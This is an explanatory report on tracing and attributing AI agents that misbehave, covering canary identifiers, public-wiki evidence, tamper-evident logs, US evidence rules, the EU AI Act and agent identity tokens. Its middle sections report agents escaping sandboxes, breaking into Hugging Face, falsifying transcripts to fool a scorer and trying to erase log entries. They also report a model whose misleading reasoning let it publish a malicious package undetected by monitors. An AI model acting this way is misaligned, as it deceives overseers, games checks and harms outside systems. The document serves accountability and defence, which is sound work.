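In one of their examples, there are 50 possible patterns. The authority secretly plants 25 of them and needs 18 to survive. A filter that removes 8 of the 50 escapes detection only if all 8 were among the 25, and the chance of that is:

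```
25/50 × 24/49 × 23/48 × ... × 18/43 ≈ 0.002
```

This is 0.2% (Chocron and colleagues give 0.38%, from an approximation). But a filter that removes 20 of the 50 patterns escapes about 93% of the time. The authority's protection therefore depends on how much damage the operator is willing to do to the agent, as well as on the mathematics.

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering out planted identifiers makes an agent less effective. When a filter tried to remove them from the hacking challenges, the agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9%, yet 77% of the identifiers in filenames survived. Filtering layout patterns reduced success much less, from 42% to 31%. In a later test with five patterns, the agent did slightly better with the filter that had the most information (25%) than with no filter (21%), which Chocron and colleagues attribute to the small number of sessions (28). The agent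 in the main hacking tests ran on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and a more capable one might handle damaged text better.

### When there is no provider to ask

The method fails if the provider refuses to search or has already deleted its logs. The provider can also miss a match if it doesn't search all the relevant logs. Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts for incidents involving its own agents and found three. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the AI agent running the scan missed a further set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Tracing is harder still when an operator rotates between providers, as the one behind the matplotlib agent did, because the authority has to ask all of them.

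The privacy objection is harder to answer. To find one agent, the provider has to search the sessions of every customer active at the time, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A government could also plant a canary on a dissident website and ask which accounts' assistants had read it. Technically, this is the same request as tracing a scammer. Chocron and colleagues recognise the risk of surveillance and retaliation. They want only authorised bodies to make requests, under legal process, and they want every request recorded and reviewed by the provider before it discloses a name. These rules restrict who may use the method, so they protect people only where somebody enforces them.

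Chocron and colleagues leave out operators who run the model on private hardware. They argue that even sophisticated attackers rent models, because the most capable ones are mostly available only from providers. That may not remain true, because an attacker can download a capable model, as Hugging Face did for its investigation. The recipient then has to rely on older leads, such as the company that rents out the server or the account on the platform where the agent appeared.

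### Agents that left messages on public wikis

In September 2026, volunteers without access to the operator's logs were able to trace a large group of agents because the agents had left messages where anyone could read them.

Most of the posts were on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks from agents using 3,700 self-chosen names. In Willison's timeline, the first posts appeared on May 24 and a human moderator cleaned them up on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22 and returned briefly on July 1 and 2.

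Volunteers kept finding more sites after the first reports, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). ITPro reports that Reuters counted ten, based on the work of six independent investigators. One was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made close to 30 edits. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Fortune (2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address. The log included the agents' queries for FBI crime data and someone's access key. A source quoted by Fortune says almost anyone could get such a key and some holders guarded theirs badly, so it may not lead to the operator.

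Several things pointed to OpenAI. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and researchers found the same kinds of obscure statistics tasks on one site after another. Anyone can claim any identity on a wiki, so the names alone prove little, but a hoax seems unlikely to run to 18,000 messages about such tasks. OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. When ITPro asked about the further sites, OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing its agents' activity, including "spam-like activity", and did not deny in the printed statement that the agents were its own.

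The sudden stop on June 22 is more ambiguous. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but their tasks may have ended. Outsiders also disagree about what the agents were doing there. Ars Technica describes a likely test of hacking ability, while Axios describes a timed test on which the agents traded answers.

In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) suggest a third possibility, that the agents were originally researching public health and other data, perhaps for an evaluation. The team, from the company Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours in late September using only public records to examine activity between March and September that earlier reports had linked to OpenAI. One preserved wiki message dates from June 21, three days after the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service. Its author, "ResearchHelperY", wanted exact prescription figures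 from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency.

The agents had sent many of their requests through public web services, so the websites they visited would have received the service's address rather than the agents' own. But one of these services publishes reports on the pages it opens, and a web archive had kept copies of other requests. Majid and colleagues worked backwards from these reports and copies.

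They found that agents had reached unreleased test versions of several websites, including the Australian institute's, and had got data from some of them. As far as they know, all the data was already public. Agents had also looked for exposed configuration files on a climate research site, and had apparently tried to make a US Department of Education database return more rows than it should. Majid and colleagues found no evidence that either attempt succeeded.

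They could not show that the agents had stayed away from sensitive data, because some records had been erased or were out of reach and might have contained anything. The public evidence also can't show how many agents there were, because the 3,700 self-chosen names might belong to more or fewer runs than there are names.

OpenAI could settle much of this from its own logs. The page where ResearchHelperY asked for the prescription figures had the invented name "AIHWPBSSequenceCollab", which is as distinctive as a deliberately planted canary string. Searching OpenAI's transcripts for that name should find the run that created the page, but it would also find every run that later read it, so investigators would still have to check which one created it.

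## Whether the records can be trusted, and whether a court will accept them

Searching OpenAI's transcripts for the name of a wiki page will identify the right run only if the transcripts are accurate. An agent with a shell can often change files on the machine where it runs, possibly including its own transcript. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, where the agent's commands can usually access them.

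### Transcripts that agents falsified

METR and Redwood Research found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face case, or about 7%. These entries showed a tool call or result that differed from what had happened. Every example they found was a small test and easy to spot. The transcripts also showed the agents' preparations.

The agents had worked out the answers to their hacking tasks by a route the tasks didn't allow, and they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for it. But OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents who discussed falsifying their transcripts always wanted to fool the scorer, not a human. A human investigator who later reads a falsified transcript will still see the same false entry.

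At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. At least a dozen helped develop tampering methods, and nearly a hundred tried them. Many also wanted to erase earlier entries. METR found no case where this worked, though a successful deletion might leave nothing to find. Agents edited the logs they could reach, but these edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism.

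METR also looked at whether agents impersonated one another on the message board, where anyone could post under any name. It reports one clear case, an accident on July 13 in which an agent confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response. A different agent noted the risk that someone might do this deliberately. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows that a message came from whoever published the key, but an agent could still publish its first key under a false name. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

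### What a hash chain proves

A *hash chain*, a common protection against later changes to a log, relies on digests. A digest, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly gives a different digest, and with a good method nobody can find other data that gives the same one.

In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Opsbot's log might look like this, with invented digests that are much shorter than real ones:

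```
36  03:12:31  write_file note.txt     previous=a41c  digest=77e0
37  03:12:40  shell sendmail          previous=77e0  digest=19b3
38  03:13:05  open_ticket "disk 2"    previous=19b3  digest=e602
```

Suppose someone wants to hide the email to the supplier.

1. They change entry 37 so that it shows a harmless command. The digest of the new entry is `c5d2`.
2. Entry 38 still contains the old digest, `19b3`, so anyone who checks the chain sees that entry 37 has changed.
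3. To avoid this, the forger puts `c5d2` into entry 38. That changes the digest of entry 38, so entry 39 no longer fits, and the forger has to recompute every entry to the end of the log.
4. A program can do this in moments. But the log now ends in a different digest, and anyone who kept a copy of the original final digest can detect the forgery.

The chain therefore gives little protection if the forger controls the whole file and nobody else has a copy of the final digest. If the company sends the latest digest to an outside organisation every ten minutes, the forger can rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last digest was sent. The outside copy also helps show whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

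A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the logging software records a harmless command at 03:12:40 when `sendmail` actually ran, the chain will preserve the false entry. The false tool calls METR found were of this kind, so a hash chain over those transcripts would have passed every check.

It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Sardianos and colleagues distinguish between proving that a log's entries are unaltered and proving that none are missing. They propose numbering the entries on each channel as they are captured, so that an entry lost afterwards leaves a gap. Numbering doesn't help if the forger controls the recording software, because the software can skip an event without using up a number.

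### Comparing independent records

A false entry is easier to detect if somebody else recorded the same event. The email about the failing disks left traces in at least four places.

| Record | What it can confirm | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Opsbot's transcript | What the model asked for and what result it received | Whether a different command ran instead |
| The server's log of program starts | That `sendmail` ran, when, and under which account | What the email contained, or why the agent sent it |
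| The company's network log | That the mail server connected to the supplier's server at 03:12:43 | Which program had written the email |
| The supplier's mail server | That the email arrived, with its text and ID | Which process at the company sent it |

If opsbot had falsified the record of call 37, the server's own log would still have shown `sendmail` starting, and the supplier would still have had the email. An agent with full control of the server might have changed both the call record and the server's log, but probably not the network log, which was on a different machine, and certainly not the supplier's copy without breaking into a second company.

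Any false result sent back to the model also appears in the model provider's log, which limits that log's usefulness here.

METR compared two records in this way. It took 100 random messages from its copy of the message board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. This is good evidence that few of the relevant agents were missing from the transcripts. Individual transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' environments sometimes reset and lost recent activity.

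Both records came from OpenAI, however, and the agents had access to some of its systems. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster that hosted it, so they could have deleted or edited messages before the copy was made. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw no successful deletions and the agents had little reason to tamper with the messages. Hugging Face's records are a stronger check on OpenAI's records because Hugging Face kept them itself.

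### HANSARD's grades of evidence

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, builds independent recording into a system before anything goes wrong. It assumes that agents may expect an investigation and that part of the logging system may be working against the investigator.

The organisation deploying the agents first publishes a signed *readiness profile*. The profile lists the channels the organisation will record and those it knows it can't, and states how long it will keep the records. If evidence is missing later, a court can tell whether the organisation never collected it or lost it.

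While the agents run, separate programs called *witnesses* record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegations. The witnesses do not follow instructions in the content they record, and they keep their signing keys in protected hardware. They number and hash-chain their entries and continuously publish digests to a log that nobody can rewrite. A gap in the numbering immediately raises an alarm, and the system can hold a suspicious action until a person approves it.

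After an incident, investigators grade each finding by the evidence behind it.

| Grade | Evidence | What investigators may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the logs | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that entries are unaltered and none are missing from the recorded channels | What the record contains |
| E2 | The same, plus reruns showing what would have happened without the suspected cause | What caused the harm |
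| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent witnesses in other organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

An organisation's preparations before an incident limit the grade its findings can reach, and later work cannot raise that limit. Every finding stays at E0 unless the organisation had sealed recording in place, which allows findings to reach E2. Reaching E3 also requires the organisation to have arranged in advance to share evidence with others.

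This is very strict. HANSARD would class the finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as only a hypothesis unless OpenAI had sealed recording of this kind in July, even though both companies' records support the finding and OpenAI admits it. A court would surely give that evidence more weight. The grades seem more useful for planning what to record than for judging evidence from systems built without such recording. Sardianos and colleagues have a good reason to be strict, because E1 evidence is easy to obtain and will be the most common kind. They warn that letting it support a claim against a named party leads investigators to accuse the wrong one with high confidence.

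HANSARD is untested, and it may not be practical for organisations to record five kinds of event at full speed. Its witnesses would miss anything an agent did through an unrecorded channel. Its alarm for attribution laundering, the spreading of an act over interchangeable agents, could go off constantly in any system that keeps spare agents for reliability. Organisations would also need a common format for exchanging evidence.

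### How many transcripts to check

Investigators with thousands of transcripts may decide to read a random sample. If 7% are altered, each transcript has a 93% chance of being unaltered, and the chance that a sample contains no altered transcript at all is:

```
30 transcripts:  0.93^30 ≈ 0.113
41 transcripts:  0.93^41 ≈ 0.051
42 transcripts:  0.93^42 ≈ 0.047
```

A sample of 30 would therefore miss the problem about 11% of the time, and investigators would need a sample of 42 to bring this below 5%. (The figures are slightly lower for a sample from a set of only 1,300.) Finding nothing in 30 transcripts is also weak evidence that the whole set is clean, because even if 9.5% were altered, about 5% of such samples would contain none.

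These figures assume that reviewers recognise every alteration they come across, which is optimistic when one line is false in a transcript of millions of words.

| Share of altered transcripts that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding none in a sample of 30 | Sample needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11% | 42 |
| Half | 34% | 85 |
| One in ten | 81% | 427 |

METR's experience suggests that recognition is the bigger problem. On their first visit to OpenAI, the investigators had an AI agent check only 10 to 30 transcripts for deception. On their second, they searched all of the roughly 285 transcripts they had. About 20 of those would have been falsified if the rate was the same. They learned of the falsification only on their third visit, when they followed up an earlier search for deception and added one for tampering. Even that search missed some cases, including one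 by the agent that had started the message board, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat above 7%.

### Mistakes by the investigators' own tools

METR's searches relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents made other mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. For example, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

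GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that METR would have noticed. Using a model from a different developer for some of the review would have reduced this concern, though such a model can also make mistakes.

Anthropic's AI-assisted review of 141,006 runs mistakenly left out the transcripts that contained a fourth case of Claude getting into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

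Closer reading could not have prevented this because the scan didn't include those transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It could still have missed an incident if the first stage didn't flag the transcript. Investigators can check for such gaps by comparing the runs they have searched with a list from another source, such as the network's record of which test machines reached the internet.

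### A model's stated reasoning

Investigators use a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted, but that reasoning may not reliably show what the model believed. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, based on Claude's repeated written statements that they were. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

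Its later analysis focused on the model Mythos 5. During a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic tested the model's explanation in several ways.

- It showed the results of the tool calls one at a time to fresh copies of the model. They judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly acknowledged such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions.
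- It replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, with added evidence that the internet was real. The model now wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.
- It told the model unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. The model then never used its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.
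- It asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged this 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was private.

The model's stated belief therefore only partly explains its behaviour. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, but found no sign that it knew its reasoning was misleading. These tests are also limited, because a replay with edited evidence isn't the original event, the wording of a question affects the answer, and AI graders classified most of the responses. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience with those two.

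Misleading reasoning can also defeat monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence when it counts against the agent. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence that the model understood the limits of its task, since the remark gave it no excuse to continue. The remark "This is a simulation" is weaker evidence of what the model believed, because it offered an excuse to continue. Either way, an investigator should look for confirmation in what the agent read and did.

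### Authenticating machine records in US courts

US federal courts consider whether a record is genuine separately from whether its contents are true. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do this for a machine's output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. In the disk example, an administrator could explain how the mail server writes its log, how accurate its clock was, and how the company made the copy for the court.

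Under Rule 902, a written certification can replace the administrator's testimony. A qualified person can certify records that an electronic system generated under Rule 902(13), and data copied from a device or file under Rule 902(14), usually by showing that the copy and the original have the same digest. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the material, and can still dispute it.

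In court, as in a hash chain, a matching digest shows only that the copy matches the original, which may be false. One of the falsified transcripts from July could probably pass this check, since it is the record that OpenAI's system stored. The opposing party could then use METR's findings to argue that the jury should give the transcript little weight, or that the system doesn't produce accurate results.

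That last argument arises because Rule 901(b)(9) mixes two questions, whether a record is genuine and whether the system behind it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses abolishing the provision for this reason and examines how federal courts applied it between January 2020 and April 2026. An October 2025 memo to the federal rules committee cautioned that abolition could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence, which would presumably include ordinary server logs.

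Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements that people make outside court, so courts have generally admitted records that a machine produced by itself. A log entry with a time and a user ID fits this category well. A model's explanation of its own conduct is a harder case, because it reads much more like testimony but lawyers can't cross-examine the model.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing evidence rules can mostly handle AI. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he notes that experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable. He sees a gap when an ordinary witness reports what an AI system concluded. For example, no rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution. An administrator's testimony that "I asked the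 agent, and it denied sending the email" would fall into the same gap, and Grok Bot's false denial shows why a court should be wary of such testimony.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would deal with part of this problem. It would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the evidence would have to meet the same tests as an expert's opinion: it must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. At present, such evidence usually only has to be relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

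Rule 707 would probably make little difference to an ordinary firewall log, but it could matter a great deal for the conclusions that AI tools draw from logs. For instance, METR's figure of about 700 attacking agents came from an AI classifier. A party offering that figure without an expert witness would have to show that the classifier was reliable, and METR warns that its tools were often unreliable.

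Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony on the draft at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department strongly opposed the draft and argued that existing rules were enough. Trial lawyers objected that the rule might make familiar evidence, such as location data, harder to use, while others worried about the cost of hiring experts.

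The committee declined to advance the draft in May 2026, and its parent committee sent it back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard a panel of experts on the proposal on October 15, though Bellin's abstract treats it as dead. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes how the panel struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, and reports no decision. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would avoid having to decide what counts as AI.

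Rule 707 also wouldn't help when a party denies that its evidence came from AI. The committee is considering a separate change to Rule 901 to address convincing fakes, but Baker Botts notes that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen a challenge of that kind.

### Keeping logs under the EU AI Act

Rules of evidence only matter if the records still exist. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some regulated products.

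| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market | Build the system so that it can automatically record relevant events throughout its life |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

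Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention periods. The "provider" here may be a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model, rather than the model provider.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they would not cover many of the agents in recent incidents. An agent that checks disks and opens tickets is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also largely excludes testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such testing.

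The three articles also don't require hash chains or independent copies. A provider could keep its logs for six months on a machine where the agent can edit them and still meet the retention period, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements might rule this out.

Six months can also be too short. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, after a log kept only for the minimum period would have expired. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping digests for years even when the logs must be deleted sooner, since digests take up little space and don't reveal what the logs contain. If another party has kept a copy of a deleted log, the digest can show whether that copy is genuine.

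## Identifiers and delegated credentials for agents

A complete and genuine log may still record only a shared account. In the disk example, the mail log led only to an account that opsbot shared with a backup script. Several research groups and standards bodies want to prevent this by giving each agent an identifier, and a record of who authorised it, before it acts.

### What an identifier can name

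An identifier could refer to any of four things, and knowing one of them doesn't reveal the others.

| What it names | In the disk example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model that opsbot calls | Which of perhaps thousands of runs acted |
| The agent product | The opsbot software | Which run acted, and for whom |
| The run | `r-5f19` | Who started it |
| The person or organisation | The company and its administrators | Which agent acted, and whether they wanted it to |

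Some agents already identify themselves loosely. Tenner's email to Schneier named a model, and Grok Bot's default network addresses identify a product, but neither identifies the specific run or customer.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving identifiers to individual instances of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. The same model can behave very differently in two sessions if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing identifiers don't distinguish instances well. A user account covers all of a user's sessions, the key a program uses with one service doesn't identify it to others, and anyone can claim to be a particular AI system by putting its name in a request.

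The proposed ID links an identifier to a set of attributes, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to that aircraft's incident and maintenance history. The attributes could include system documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any runs that started the current run or that it started.

Chan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts subagents at several AI companies. Each subagent gives its ID to the telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs could save time, because the police might also find the agent and user by tracing network addresses.

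The links between runs are easy to break. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one by hand, and the AI company may then see two unrelated runs.

A recipient also needs some assurance that the ID arrived unaltered, came from the claimed issuer and belongs to the run that presents it. Encryption and digital signatures can help with all three, but they can't show that the issuer is honest or filled in the attributes correctly.

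### Adding a record of authority

An identifier for a run doesn't show that anyone authorised it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would add this using *tokens*, small pieces of signed data that a program presents to get access. Their design has three:

- The user's ID token represents the person, and is the same kind that people use when they log in to one website through another.
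- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

A website that trusts the login service can then check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for, and whether that person permitted the action.

Users would probably prefer to write permissions in plain language, but South and colleagues consider such wording too imprecise to enforce. They propose having an AI model translate the user's words into exact rules about resources, such as folders or datasets, and ask the user to approve the result. Rules about resources are easier to enforce than rules about tasks. For example, a mail server can check whether an address is on a customer list more easily than it can judge whether a message is about renewals.

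The design builds on OAuth, the system that already lets people give applications access to their mailboxes. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an existing OAuth extension, partly overlaps with the design. It defines how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. With *impersonation*, the new token identifies only the user, so the server that receives it can't tell the program from the user. With *delegation*, the token identifies both. If Summer Yue's agent had used a delegation token, the mailbox log could have shown that an agent deleted the emails on her behalf.

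The login service also has to verify that the program asking for a token is the agent. It can do this by checking the program's *workload credential*, which the platform running the program issues automatically and replaces after a short time. The main open standard for these credentials is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone). Uber, Stripe and Netflix use it, according to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol.

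A workload credential identifies a running program but doesn't give it permission to do anything. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a proposed security design, therefore gives each agent a workload credential, plus a short-lived OAuth token for each kind of action it may take.

### A worked example

In this invented case, Maria authorises an agent called planner to email the customers on a list called renewals between 14:00 and 15:00. Her company's login server gives planner this token, simplified here:

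```
id:       t-901
sub:      maria@example.org
act:      { sub: planner, run: r-71 }
may_act:  { sub: writer }
scope:    send-mail:renewals
aud:      mail.example.org
exp:      15:00
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies Maria, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The `may_act` field identifies another agent that may act for her. The `scope` field limits what the holder may do, `aud` identifies the server that should accept the token, and `exp` gives its expiry time. The company added the `run` field itself, because the standard doesn't require a token to identify a run.

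Planner decides to leave the French-speaking customers to the second agent, writer.

1. Planner starts writer and passes it token `t-901`.
2. Writer sends the login server this token and its own workload credential, and asks for permission to email the French-speaking customers.
3. The login server checks both, confirms that `may_act` names writer, and makes sure that the request doesn't go beyond what Maria allowed.
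4. It issues a new token to writer:

```
id:       t-902
sub:      maria@example.org
act:      { sub: writer, run: r-72,
            act: { sub: planner, run: r-71 } }
scope:    send-mail:renewals-french
aud:      mail.example.org
exp:      15:00
```

The agents appear in reverse order, with the current one on the outside.

The agent writer submits a message at 14:26. The mail server verifies the login server's signature on the token and checks that the token is meant for this server and hasn't expired. It then checks that it accepts mail from writer and that the recipient is on the French part of the list.

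The mail server does not check planner. Under Jones's standard, earlier agents in the chain are "informational only", and a server must not use them to decide whether to grant access. The mail server therefore relies on the login server to have checked the handover, and copies planner's name into its log:

```
14:26:10 accepted id=8E12C4 for=maria by=writer/r-72 via=planner/r-71
         token=t-902 to=claire@client.example
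14:31:47 refused  for=maria by=writer/r-72 via=planner/r-71
         token=t-902 to=news@paper.example reason=not-on-list
```

Each entry links the action to a run and a person, which took three separate records in the disk example. The log doesn't show why writer tried to contact a newspaper, so an investigator would still need the transcript. Maria's name also doesn't mean she approved the wording of the first message, only that she authorised an agent to write to the list.

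The one-hour limit matters because cancelling a token may not cancel the tokens that came from it. If Maria cancels `t-901` at 14:30, the writer agent may still be able to use `t-902` until 15:00, since the standard doesn't tie a new token to the old one. A company that wants a cancellation to reach every agent has to arrange this itself.

### Signed web requests

Maria's company runs both the login server and the mail server, so it can decide what the fields mean on both. A website that an agent visits for the first time usually has no arrangement with the agent's operator. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a method for this situation.

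*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can identify itself to a website. The agent signs its request with a private key and includes a web address. The website fetches the matching public key from that address and verifies the signature, much as a mail server does with DKIM. The website can then record, limit or block the address, as websites now do with IP addresses. The agent keeps its reputation when its owner replaces the key, because the address stays the same.

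A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anybody authorised the request. The covered parts may include little more than the website's name, in which case someone who copies a signed request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that agents sign more of each request.

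A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent's owner publish a card with the agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests. Websites can count signed requests, but it is hard to measure what share of all agents sign theirs, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser and doesn't sign its requests may look like a human visitor.

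### How far the standards have got

The basic parts exist, but the rules for combining them are still in draft.

| Mechanism | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard since January 2020 | Common rules for checking a chain of several agents |
| SPIFFE workload credentials | Established standard | A finished standard for using them to log in to OAuth servers |
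| Web Bot Auth signatures | Working-group draft of September 2026 | Authorisation and delegation, which the draft leaves out |
| Rules for chains of agents in OAuth | Several drafts from 2026 | Agreement on one of them |

The status of SPIFFE comes from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal and technical controls on agents.

Chains of agents are the hardest part. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the existing standard lets a token list earlier agents but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the list when one token is exchanged for another. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that there is no consistent way to indicate each actor's type, so a server may be unable to tell an AI agent from an ordinary program. Maria's company could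 settle both points for itself, but if writer belonged to a translation agency with its own login server, the two companies would first have to agree on a format.

*AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of these standards, found none that was ready for production use and let every server along a chain trace the authority back to a person. *AIP* had compared four drafts a month earlier and reached a similar conclusion. The authorisation section of one draft read "TODO Security". Payments are further along. Under a protocol called AP2, the user signs a mandate that the agent presents to payment services. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this as the exception among current approaches.

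NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to *Before the Tool Call* (2026). The initiative covers industry standards, protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also issued a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. *AI Identity* reports that the centre's project describes the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a serious obstacle to adoption.

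Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage, and that it was too soon to say whether they would be effective or practical at scale. The drafts published since then answer many technical questions, but they aren't evidence that the schemes work in practice.

### Who has to do what

Researchers, officials and companies who met in Singapore in May 2026 reached a consensus on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, traceable identity, calls for unique identifiers that others can verify. The credentials that go with them should have a defined scope and a time limit, and the agent should be unable to transfer them. The consensus divides the work among four parties:

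| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model's origin and capabilities, and announce significant changes to it |
| Agent developer | Build the systems that issue credentials, and let agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what |
| Deployer (the operator, in the terms used here) | Set identity rules that suit the agent's work, manage its credentials, and check them again when the agent or model changes |
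| Cloud platform | Provide secure environments to which credentials are tied, so that a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere |

Organisations also need a policy for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them. Their credentials could expire, pass to someone else or require new approval. Such a policy would cover, for example, an agent that still sends a weekly message after the employee who scheduled it has left.

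This division of duties suits a company with an IT department better than the student in Manchester who ran an OpenClaw agent by himself, because OpenClaw's developers can build in the credentials but can't make him use them.

### When the name is wrong or missing

A flaw in Maria's example shows why the Singapore principle says agents shouldn't be able to transfer credentials. After the handover, writer still holds `t-901`. If it presents that token instead of its own, the mail server will let it email the whole renewals list and will wrongly record planner as the sender. The company could prevent this by having the mail server also require the workload credential of the agent named in the token.

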